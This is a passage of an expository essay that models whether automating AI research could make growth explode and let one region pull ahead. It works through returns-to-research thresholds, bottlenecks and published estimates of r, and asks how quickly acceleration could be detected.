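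With human researchers, technology could not speed up its own growth in this way. Kremer considered a model in which it does so regardless of population, strongly enough to explain the long-run data. Under that model, the postwar doubling of technology would have raised its growth rate eightfold, which did not happen. This objection does not apply to AI labor, because better software directly adds to the number of researchers.

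Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers working to make computers faster. The researchers run on those computers, so if the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff's example has no β, so the tenth doubling takes no more research than the first, whereas real chip design has needed ever more labor and capital.

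The software-only equation no longer contains output. The gap between two regions depends on their software efficiency and their compute, with C^λ replacing k. A company with little output and many chips could therefore lead a country with neither chips nor good software. Growth depends on output again only if regions pay for compute out of their output.

Suppose that a region keeps its research compute in fixed proportion to its output, and let A stand for technology in general, so that output rises in proportion to A. Compute then rises in proportion to A as well. Replacing C with A in the equation adds another λ to the exponent:

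dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+2λ−β)

Output is proportional to A, so it follows the same law, with ε = 2λ − β. Doubling A now quadruples research effort, because there are twice as many chips and each delivers twice as much labor. Research labor can therefore accumulate, as people did in Kremer's model, but the equation has no equivalent of the fall in birth rates.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of acceleration. In the technological loop, better technology makes research more productive, as when better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines and more research. The model has several research sectors, so the technological loop can also run between them, for example from software to chip design and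 back.

The distinction matters for a two-region claim because the loops run at different speeds and need different inputs. Ord notes that redesigning the software around an AI model can take seconds and improving its training takes months, whereas developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. The economic loop also needs factories, power stations and customers. A region that cannot buy or make more chips still has the technological loop, but its larger output gives it no advantage there, so the argument that the biggest economy will outgrow the rest relies on the economic loop.

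### Partial automation

AI will probably take over research gradually, with people still doing part of it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a task model for this. Research consists of many tasks, and the automation share f is the fraction that machines do. A simple form of such a model is

E = H^(1−f) × (C × A)^f

where H is the number of human researchers. As f rises, weight shifts from people to machines. With f at zero, effort is just H and Jones's modern case returns. With f at 1, it is C × A. In between, 1 percent more machine labor raises research effort by f percent.

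If H is fixed, partial automation multiplies λ by f wherever λ came from machine labor. The software-only exponent becomes fλ − β, and the exponent with both loops becomes 2fλ − β. The table below uses λ = 1 and β = 1.5 for illustration only.

| Research tasks automated | Growth exponent, technological loop only | Growth exponent, both loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −1.0 | −0.5 |
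| 75% | −0.75 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.5 | +0.5 |

In this example, software alone never produces hyperbolic growth, even if every research task is automated. With the economic loop added, growth becomes exponential at 75 percent automation and hyperbolic above that. An economy could therefore automate most of its research before a leader would tend to pull away.

Automating ordinary production also strengthens the economic loop. If machines do half the tasks in production and their number rises with output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 2 percent, because the extra output is used to add machines, which raise output further. Automation outside research can therefore make up for some of the lack of automation within it. In a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that fully automating software research, with only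 5 percent automation in other sectors, led to a blow-up within six years.

How well this carries over to real research depends on whether plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Suppose that machines do 90 percent of the tasks and machine labor rises a thousandfold. In the formula above, research effort rises about 500-fold. But if the tasks must be done one after another and originally took equal time, the 10 percent still done by humans limits the speedup to just under tenfold. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised this objection in 2019, arguing that what is essential and hard to improve may constrain growth more than what an economy does well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Anyone who claims that research effort can grow with output therefore has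 to defend how fast f approaches 1 as well as the level it eventually reaches.

### More labor, not more intelligence

In these equations, doubling A gives a region twice as many AI researchers, but their ability never increases. Ord therefore calls the process an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", and says that an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modeled. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more effective.

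A practical reason to count labor instead is that nobody agrees on a numerical scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale affects the growth rate. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, but exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. A growth exponent estimated on one scale would not apply to the other, whereas twice as many researchers is the same quantity however one measures their ability.

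The count can also overstate what a leader has gained. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that performance may plateau on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited compute. A leader with a thousand times the follower's AI labor would then still need people for those tasks, which would keep its automation share below 1.

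## Check whether returns to research pass the threshold

Growth accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed a threshold. That threshold depends on how much of the economy feeds back into research.

### Software research on a fixed stock of chips

With fixed compute, software efficiency has a growth exponent of λ − β. In terms of r, this is

ε = λ − β = β × (r − 1)

Since β is positive, ε is positive whenever r is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same condition and uses Davidson's term for the result, a "software-only singularity".

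Suppose a region permanently doubles its research effort. Software efficiency eventually becomes 2^r times what it would have been, so the same chips supply 2^r times as much research labor. If r is 1.25, that is 2.4 times as much, which is more than enough to sustain the doubling. If r is 0.8, it is only 1.7 times as much, so each round of progress supports a smaller next round.

The two regions in the table have equal compute and λ = 1, and the leader's software starts out twice as efficient as the follower's. Each entry is the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the follower's after the leader's software has improved by the factor at the top of the column.

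| r | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.005 | 1.0005 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 10.2 | infinite at the blow-up time |
| 2 | 5.3 | 26 | 199 | infinite at the blow-up time |

Above the threshold, the regions diverge. At the threshold, both grow exponentially and the ratio between them stays constant. Below it, the leader's relative advantage shrinks, though slowly if r is close to 1.

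If r is below 1 but the leader has x times as much compute, the ratio of software efficiencies tends to x^(r/(1−r)), whatever it was at the start. With r at 0.8, twice the compute eventually gives the leader software that is 16 times as efficient, and therefore 32 times as much AI research labor. The effect of a head start in software fades, but a region with more chips can still keep a large, constant proportional lead. At r = 1, the region with more compute grows at a permanently higher exponential rate.

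Compute also matters above the threshold, where it can decide which region blows up first. A region with x times the compute blows up first unless its rival's software is more than x^(r/(r−1)) times as efficient. If r is 1.25, twice the compute makes up for software that is up to 32 times less efficient.

ε depends on β as well as r. If r is 1.25, ε is 0.2 when β is 0.8 but only 0.1 when β is 0.4. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that the best-known estimates of research productivity identify the ratio λ/β but not whether both parameters are high or both low. Such estimates could establish that two regions will diverge, but not how much the leader must grow before its share becomes overwhelming.

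Ord uses the letter r differently, for the whole power on A in the software equation. That power is 1 + λ − β, or 1 + ε in the notation used here. Both versions of r have a threshold of 1, so the difference is easy to miss. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, returns to research are 2, but Ord's r is 1.5. With λ = 1 and β = 2, returns to research are 0.5 and Ord's r is 0.

### The whole economy

Once output pays for more machines, r no longer has to exceed 1. Suppose that production uses technology A, accumulable capital K, which includes chips and robots, and a factor Z that investment cannot enlarge:

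Y = A × K^(1−θ) × Z^θ

Z could be land, or the labor of people whom machines cannot replace. The exponent θ (theta) is the factor's share of income in a competitive economy. A fixed fraction of the machines does research, so

growth rate of A = c × K^λ × A^(−β)

Balanced growth means that all the growth rates stay constant, which imposes two requirements. In research, K^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so technology must grow r times as fast as capital. In production, capital has to grow as fast as output:

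growth rate of K = growth rate of A + (1 − θ) × growth rate of K

Capital therefore grows 1/θ times as fast as technology. One percent more capital supports r percent more technology, which in turn supports r/θ percent more capital. If r is larger than θ, each round of this feedback adds more than the last and growth accelerates. If r equals θ, growth is exponential. If r is smaller than θ, growth cannot remain exponential while Z is fixed.

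Trammell and Korinek derive an equivalent condition, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write it as λ/β plus capital's exponent exceeding 1. A common estimate of λ/β for the American economy is 0.32, so capital's exponent only has to be about 0.68 or more. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that standard research-based growth models robustly predict explosive growth if AI can substitute for human labor.

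How far the threshold falls depends on which inputs cannot be accumulated. If machines can replace people everywhere, only natural resources cannot be accumulated. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5 percent, so r has to exceed only about 0.05. If research runs on machines but production still needs people, and people earn about two-thirds of income as they do now, the threshold is about 2/3. It returns to 1 if extra machines are of little use without extra workers, because output then rises only in proportion to technology.

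Shares behave as before, with θ in place of 1. Above the threshold, a region that starts ahead in both machines and technology increases its lead. If one region has more machines and the other has better technology, we cannot tell from their current outputs which will blow up first. Below the threshold, the ratio of outputs tends to a constant determined by how much of the fixed factor each region has.

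Very fast growth can also leave the ratio unchanged. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy with fully automated production in which technology improves at a constant rate. Output then grows 1/θ times as fast as technology, so if θ is 5 percent, technology growth of 1 percent a year produces output growth of 20 percent a year. Two such regions would each double their output in less than four years, and the ratio between their outputs would stay the same.

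The share θ may not stay low. If the economy cannot do without some natural resource and cannot use it more efficiently, the resource's share of income grows as machines become plentiful. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of acceleration before θ rises far enough to reverse the inequality.

### The exponent near the blow-up

To find out how steeply the regions diverge, we need ε as well as the threshold. Let each region invest a fixed fraction s of its output, so that dK/dt = s × Y, and ignore depreciation, which is negligible once growth is fast. Then try a solution in which capital and technology both blow up at time T:

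K is proportional to (T − t)^(−κ), and A is proportional to (T − t)^(−a)

A quantity that follows such a law has a growth rate proportional to 1/(T − t). Capital's growth rate is proportional to A × K^(−θ), and technology's to K^λ × A^(−β). Both expressions must therefore rise as 1/(T − t), which requires

a − θκ = 1

λκ − βa = 1

The solution is κ = (1 + β)/(λ − βθ) and a = (λ + θ)/(λ − βθ). Both are positive only if λ exceeds βθ, which is the condition r > θ again. Output is proportional to dK/dt, so it rises with a power of κ + 1. Under hyperbolic growth this power equals 1/ε, and therefore

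ε = (λ − βθ) / (λ − βθ + 1 + β)

We can check this with λ = 1, β = 2 and θ = 1/4. Returns to research are 1/2, too low for software alone but above θ. The formulas give κ = 6 and a = 2.5. Substituting these into the two requirements gives 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and 6 − 5 = 1. The production function gives output a power of 2.5 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, so ε is 1/7, which matches the formula.

A common shortcut is to assume that capital stays proportional to output. This gives the right threshold but the wrong exponent, λ − βθ, which is 1/2 in the example instead of 1/7. The assumption is reasonable while growth is slow compared with depreciation, but near the blow-up output grows faster than the capital stock because capital takes time to accumulate.

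The value of ε greatly affects regional shares. With a 10 percent head start, the growth a leader needs to reach 99 percent of combined output rises from about 34,000-fold at ε = 1/2 to about 6.5 trillion-fold at ε = 1/7. In this version of the model, ε cannot exceed 1/2 as long as λ is at most 1, so it cannot equal the exponent of 1 used in the simplest examples. ε can be higher if better technology also makes each machine a better researcher.

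Substitution shows that a path to infinity exists, but a separate proof is needed to show that an economy starting elsewhere will end up on it. Philip Trammell found an error in the proof that Aghion, Jones and Jones published in 2019 and supplied a correct one. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) contains a later, shorter proof written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### Adding up the feedback loops

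Real economies do several kinds of research, with different returns, and automate them at different speeds. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for this case. Growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is an automation share, and each r is the returns to one kind of research. The subscripts stand for goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A). α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery.

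The terms add because the amount of AI labor is the product of three factors: the labor that software gets from each unit of computation, the computation that each dollar of chips provides, and the dollars spent on chips. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors.

Suppose AI labor rises by 1 percent. Effort in software research then rises by f_S percent, which eventually improves software by f_S × r_S percent. Hardware improves by f_H × r_H percent in the same way. In goods production, AI does a fraction f_Y of labor's work, so output rises by f_Y percent once ordinary capital has caught up. Other technology improves by f_A × r_A percent. Dividing this improvement by 1 − α gives the resulting rise in output, including the effect of the ordinary capital that the extra output pays for. The extra output from both sources pays for more chips.

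If the four effects add up to more than 1 percent, the initial increase in AI labor has produced a larger one. The made-up values in the following table show how this can happen when no single loop is strong enough.

| Feedback loop | Automation share | Returns to research | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| Goods production | 5% | (none) | 0.05 |
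| Other technology, with α = 1/3 | 5% | 1/3 | 0.025 |
| Sum | | | 1.025 |

Fully automating software research is not enough to pass the threshold here, but adding a small amount of automation elsewhere is. This result is fragile, because if returns to hardware research were 2 instead of 3, the sum would be 0.975, which is below the threshold.

Both earlier thresholds are special cases. If software research is the only automated activity, the condition reduces to r_S > 1. If AI does all the research on other technology but none on software or hardware, the condition becomes r_A > (1 − α) × (1 − f_Y). The right-hand side is θ, the share of income that still goes to human labor.

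A claim about two regions needs a separate sum for each. A region can count the hardware term only if its own AI labor improves the chips it uses. If it buys chips that another region designed, it has to leave that term out, which lowers the sum in the table to 0.875. The sum for the world as a whole can therefore be above 1 even if no single region passes.

### Bottlenecks

The condition treats each automation share as a fixed weight, which is right only if plentiful work on some tasks makes up fairly well for scarce work on others. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well it does. At σ = 1, the fixed weights are correct. Below 1, tasks are poor substitutes, and the scarcest ones increasingly determine the total.

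With σ below 1, there is a ceiling on research effort that no number of chips can raise. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, total effort cannot exceed what people could do alone by more than a factor of

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

At 90 percent automation, the limit is tenfold if σ is zero, as in the earlier example, and 100-fold if σ is 1/2. As effort approaches this ceiling, additional AI labor adds almost nothing, so the weight to use in the explosion condition falls towards zero. An economy could therefore meet the condition today and fail it later, even if f doesn't change.

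The ceiling rises as f rises, so the outcome depends on how fast automation advances. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) analyzes this for software research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people. In this setting, growth explodes only if efficiency improves fast enough (the familiar condition r > 1) and the share of tasks that only people can do also shrinks fast enough. Exceeding one condition can't compensate for failing the other, because the remaining human tasks hold research back if there is too little automation, while automation just spreads the same compute over more tasks if efficiency improves too little.

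For example, if r is 1.25 and σ is 1/2, the human-only share has to fall by more than 24 percent each time software efficiency doubles. If σ is zero, it has to fall by more than 43 percent. In both cases, the share can stay above zero. The weaker of the two conditions also sets the exponent, so a region with very high returns to efficiency but barely enough automation would pull away slowly.

Economists who doubt that growth will explode soon emphasize these bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the scarce tasks weak links. For instance, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In this view, growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

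Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much difference weak links could make. If AI became infinitely productive at everything software does now, which accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent with σ at 1/2. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by 50 percent. The result is sensitive to σ, since at 3/4 the same change in cognitive work would raise GDP 3.4-fold. These calculations give one-time gains with everything else held fixed, so they leave out the effect of AI on research.

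Jones and Tonetti also find historical evidence that automation has to keep advancing. In their baseline, if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. With a lower σ of 0.1, the figure is 57 percent. They used ChatGPT's research tool to date when tasks became automated, a measurement they call "heroic", so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

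Tadepalli's analysis shows why Davidson and colleagues can be right that automation overcomes bottlenecks if it is fast enough, but their reply does not establish that automation will be that fast.

Jones and Tonetti also have an explosion threshold, so the two sides agree on more than the debate suggests. In their threshold, returns to research are multiplied by how strongly new ideas raise the productivity of people and machines. They consider three futures. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on the threshold. In the version of their model based on the whole business sector, these futures look the same for about 75 years, so past growth is little help in choosing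 between them.

Some essential tasks may permanently require a person. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, and that machines with all of them could do any task, including tasks nobody has invented yet. They add that growth can continue if the bottleneck is confined to consumer services, because machines could still build more machines. The need for human kindergarten teachers is therefore a weaker objection to growth in a leader's industrial capacity than to growth in its total output. A task in research or chip manufacturing that only people could do would be a more serious obstacle.

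Research could also stall for reasons that the automation share doesn't measure. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which experiments must be done in sequence, so adding researchers can raise the growth rate only up to a limit. In other models, faster innovation makes each invention obsolete sooner, which reduces the profit from inventing it and discourages investment. AI research may also need information that only real economic activity generates. A large economy would produce more of this information and so have an advantage even in software.

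### Timing and the location of ideas

A region can be well above the threshold and still take decades to accelerate. Jones and Tonetti's measure is about twice the level required for an explosion in the faster of their two scenarios, where all machines improve as quickly as computers have. A one-equation approximation of that scenario gives a blow-up after 23 years, but in the full simulation the blow-up takes about 40 years because weak links hold growth back for much of that time.

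Ord shows that when improvement comes in discrete rounds, whether technology diverges in finite time depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. If the nth round takes 1/n years, technology does not diverge in finite time, however much each round adds. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, it does, even if that round adds only 1/n to the level of technology. Passing the r threshold in the continuous equations does not establish that rounds of chip design or AI training can shorten this fast.

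The thresholds also assume that new ideas stay in the region where they were found. If ideas spread immediately, even an r far above the threshold does not make the regions diverge.

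## Put numbers on the returns to research

Since the 1930s, American technology has grown about a third as fast as the research effort behind it. The density of transistors on computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the effort that went into chip research. Both ratios are estimates of r, since under steady growth

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

with both rates taken over the same period.

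Both figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. For the whole economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that more machines and labor cannot explain, and effort by research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. This gives an r of 0.32. For chips, density doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor) of 0.35 a year. Research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 0.07 a year, and dividing 0.35 by 0.07 gives 5.

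### A worked case for AI software

Tadepalli applies the same method to AI models. The technology is efficiency, the amount of useful work a unit of compute delivers on a fixed set of tasks. Tadepalli pools four estimates and estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, a rate of 0.92. The measure of research effort is the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a rate of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, just above the software threshold of 1.

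The four estimates of efficiency progress disagree widely. The table divides each of them by the same growth in research staff.

| Measure of efficiency progress | Improvement per year | Growth rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
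| Compute needed for a fixed performance in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Language model gains that do not depend on the scale of training | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first measure is the most relevant to the software loop, because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. But it is based on the prices of a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. That range alone would put r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2.

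The periods also differ, since the staff numbers start in late 2022 and the training estimates for language models cover 2012 to 2023. The formula assumes steady growth, so the ratio understates r if efficiency progress was still speeding up in response to the recent hiring.

### The published estimates

Most attempts to measure r for software give a value near 1 or somewhat above it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates 0.83 from the history of chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports higher values for computer vision and language models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates a range of 1 to 4 by comparing how quickly efficiency doubles in several fields with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 1.2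 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and warn that guesswork and judgment significantly influence their results.

Alan Chan and 21 co-authors give a more recent figure in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). Li and colleagues report that paper's central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39.

| Source | Technology | r | Range |
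|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | American economy | 0.32 | |
| Bloom and colleagues | Chip density | 5 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | | 1 to 4 |
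| Chan and colleagues | AI software | 1.39 | |
| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The rows of the table are not fully independent. Two use computer vision directly, and Tadepalli's pooled figure draws on it too. Chan and colleagues cite a 90 percent interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094. This matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision to two decimal places, so the two papers probably share that estimate. Of the six ranges, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it.

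A λ of 1.40 is unusual. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies yearly progress by 2.6, so researchers help one another more than they duplicate work. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1, as do Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. The growth exponent for software is 0.39 when λ is 1.40. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β has to be 0.72, and the exponent falls to 0.28.

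### How much automation is enough

We can now put numbers into the multi-sector condition. Take r as 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for all other technology, and let a third of income go to ordinary capital. If AI does the same fraction f of the work everywhere, the four feedback loops add up to

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48) = 7.48 × f

The first 1 stands for goods production and the second for software research. The sum exceeds 1 once f is above 13 percent, the threshold Davidson and colleagues report. If AI does only software and chip research, the sum is 6 × f and the threshold is 17 percent. If AI does only software research, the sum reaches 1 when AI does all of it, but never exceeds 1.

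These results depend mostly on the returns to chip research. Lowering the returns for software from 1 to the chess estimate of 0.83 raises the first threshold only from 13 to 14 percent, while lowering the returns for chips from 5 to 1 raises it to 29 percent. The low thresholds therefore depend on chip research yielding the same returns as it did during the half century of Moore's law.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere blows up within six years. Its sum is 1.32, and chips contribute 0.25 of the 0.32 above the threshold. If r were 0.83 for software and 1 for chips, the same automation shares would give a sum of only 0.95, and there would be no explosion.

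Estimates that consider software alone can give earlier dates. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that Chan and colleagues expect full automation of AI research to make progress ten times faster in about a year and a half. The hyperbolic formula gives nearly the same answer. If ε is 0.39 and software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it has risen tenfold after 17 months, when a tenth of the time remains.

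Small changes in r shift these dates a lot. Li and colleagues spread r over the interval that Chan and colleagues cite and find a 74 percent chance that r exceeds 1. When it does, the median blow-up time is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance that blow-up takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. They offer these figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

All the dates also leave out the fixed delays between rounds of improvement that, in Ord's analysis, prevent a blow-up. Li and colleagues work out a case where every improvement takes three months to deploy. With r at 1.39, the logarithm of software efficiency then doubles about every six months, still far faster than exponential growth.

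### Why the software estimates are weak

The largest gap in the estimates is compute. AI researchers run experiments, and the hardware for them grew alongside the number of staff. An estimate based only on staff numbers misses part of the growth in research effort and so attributes too much progress to each researcher. Whitfill and Wu therefore model effort as a combination of labor and research compute.

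To see how large the error could be, suppose that labor and experiments each count for half of research effort, and that compute for experiments grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the training compute of leading models. Effort would then have grown at a rate of 1.18 a year instead of 0.86, which would lower Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.78. In the software-only loop, the stock of chips is fixed, so adding AI researchers raises effort only half as much as before. This halves the return that determines whether growth accelerates to 0.39, well below the threshold.

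The outcome would change if more researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing them better. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily labor replaces compute range from not at all to very easily, so the question remains open. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers.

Some efficiency gains may also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. The second factor is in the fourth row of the earlier table, with an implied r of 0.10.

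If this is right, past progress came largely from discovering methods that are more useful with more hardware, and a region with a fixed stock of chips should not expect the same returns. A region with more chips would also gain more from the same idea. The value of 0.10 may be too low, since it covers only the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues account for, but it shows how much the answer can change even when the underlying history is the same.

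Research effort is hard to measure even without these complications. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and counting a laboratory's own staff misses the academic work it uses. The bias could be in either direction, depending on whether the uncounted research grew faster or slower than the counted research. They conclude that controlled experiments would settle more than further analysis of old data.

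### Efficiency is not capability

All the estimates of r for software concern efficiency. Tadepalli's other condition, that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough, needs separate evidence.

That evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days. To turn this length into an automation share, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to some length and none beyond it, and that long tasks become rarer in a regular way. In the baseline, each doubling of task length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Software improvements account for 46 percent of the progress, and larger training runs for the rest.

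On these assumptions, capability returns are 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), where anything above 1 is enough. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and it was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of 200,000 simulations. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the simulations, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the variation in whether growth explodes, more than the other five inputs combined.

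Researchers at Forethought estimate about a 50 percent chance that software research alone can sustain acceleration. The estimate rises to about 65 percent if AI also does the research on chip technology, and to about 80 percent if it also takes over chip production. The first figure is close to Tadepalli's 49 percent, but the agreement means little because Tadepalli's figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which includes Forethought's own estimates. Tadepalli also says the figure is not a probability.

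The second figure, odds of 65 percent, is surprisingly low given the multi-sector condition. If AI did all software and chip research, the values used above would give a sum of 6, far over the threshold. Forethought may doubt that chip research will keep yielding such high returns, or may doubt the simple model itself.

### What company data show about automation

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so the automation share has to come from indirect evidence. The most direct figure so far comes from Anthropic, where, according to GovAI, AI systems completed 26 percent of internal AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each, but the company published only the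 totals.

If we take 26 percent at face value as the automation share for software research, it contributes 0.26 to the multi-sector sum. If AI did nothing in production or other research, it would have to do about 15 percent of chip research to bring the sum to 1. Anthropic's figure doesn't cover chip research, which happens mostly at other companies.

The speed of the change also matters for Tadepalli's capability condition. The human share of the work fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, a rate of 0.70 a year, whereas Tadepalli's calibration implies about 2.5. Substituting the slower rate lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to just below 1, so capability could be as close to the threshold as efficiency is. Two data points are weak evidence, though, and because AI's share jumped from 1 to 26 percent, the human share may now be falling faster than the average suggests. The figure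 also measures work that staff handed over and still supervised, whereas the share in the model is work that AI could do without them.

OpenAI's usage data are a less direct measure of the automation share. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 report that coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Running time does not measure how much research the agents accomplished, and OpenAI notes that compute increased over the same period and that human direction remained important. A task-completion rate might show that AI completes half the tasks of a certain length that staff give it, but we would still need to know how much of all research consists of such tasks and whether staff left out the ones they expected AI to fail. Neither kind of data gives r, because neither relates research effort to the progress it produced.

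### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Even if r is hard to estimate in advance, an observer might be able to detect acceleration once it starts. Li and colleagues calculate how much data this would take under favorable conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each one raises software efficiency by the same percentage. The average wait between improvements stays constant under steady growth and shrinks by a fixed percentage each time under acceleration. The observer sees every improvement and knows the initial rate and how strong any acceleration would be. The table shows how many improvements the observer needs to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with an error rate of 5 percent, for ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months.

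| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

The observer can recognize acceleration with more than half the time left if progress consists of many small steps, but almost too late to use that knowledge if progress comes in a few large jumps.

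The number of improvements needed is roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3), so if acceleration is one-eighth as strong, the observer needs four times as many. For r = 1.07 with λ at 1, ε is 0.065. The observer would need about 425 improvements of 1 percent, which would take two years, but the blow-up would be more than eight years away.

A real observer would need more observations. Li and colleagues expect that not knowing the initial rate would raise the required number by about 60 percent, though they have not proved it. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number is enough, because sufficiently weak acceleration always looks like steady growth. Improvements are also hard to count. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and three were withdrawn a day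 later because of a sign error. It isn't obvious how many new ideas the manuscripts contain.

### Two regions with r between 0.9 and 1.4

The evidence on software is compatible with values of r from 0.9 to 1.4. The next table shows what these values imply for two regions that copy nothing from each other and have fixed stocks of chips, with λ = 1. In the second and third columns, the leader starts with twice the software efficiency and the same compute. In the last column, the regions start with equal software efficiency, but the leader has twice the compute.

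| r | Better software: ratio after the leader's software improves 1,000-fold | Better software: improvement needed for 99% of AI research labor | More compute: ratio after the leader's software improves 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 | never reached | 17 |
| 1 | 2 | never reached | 32 |
| 1.07 | 2.9 | 27 trillion-fold | 47 |
| 1.4 | 27 | 6,700-fold | 139 |

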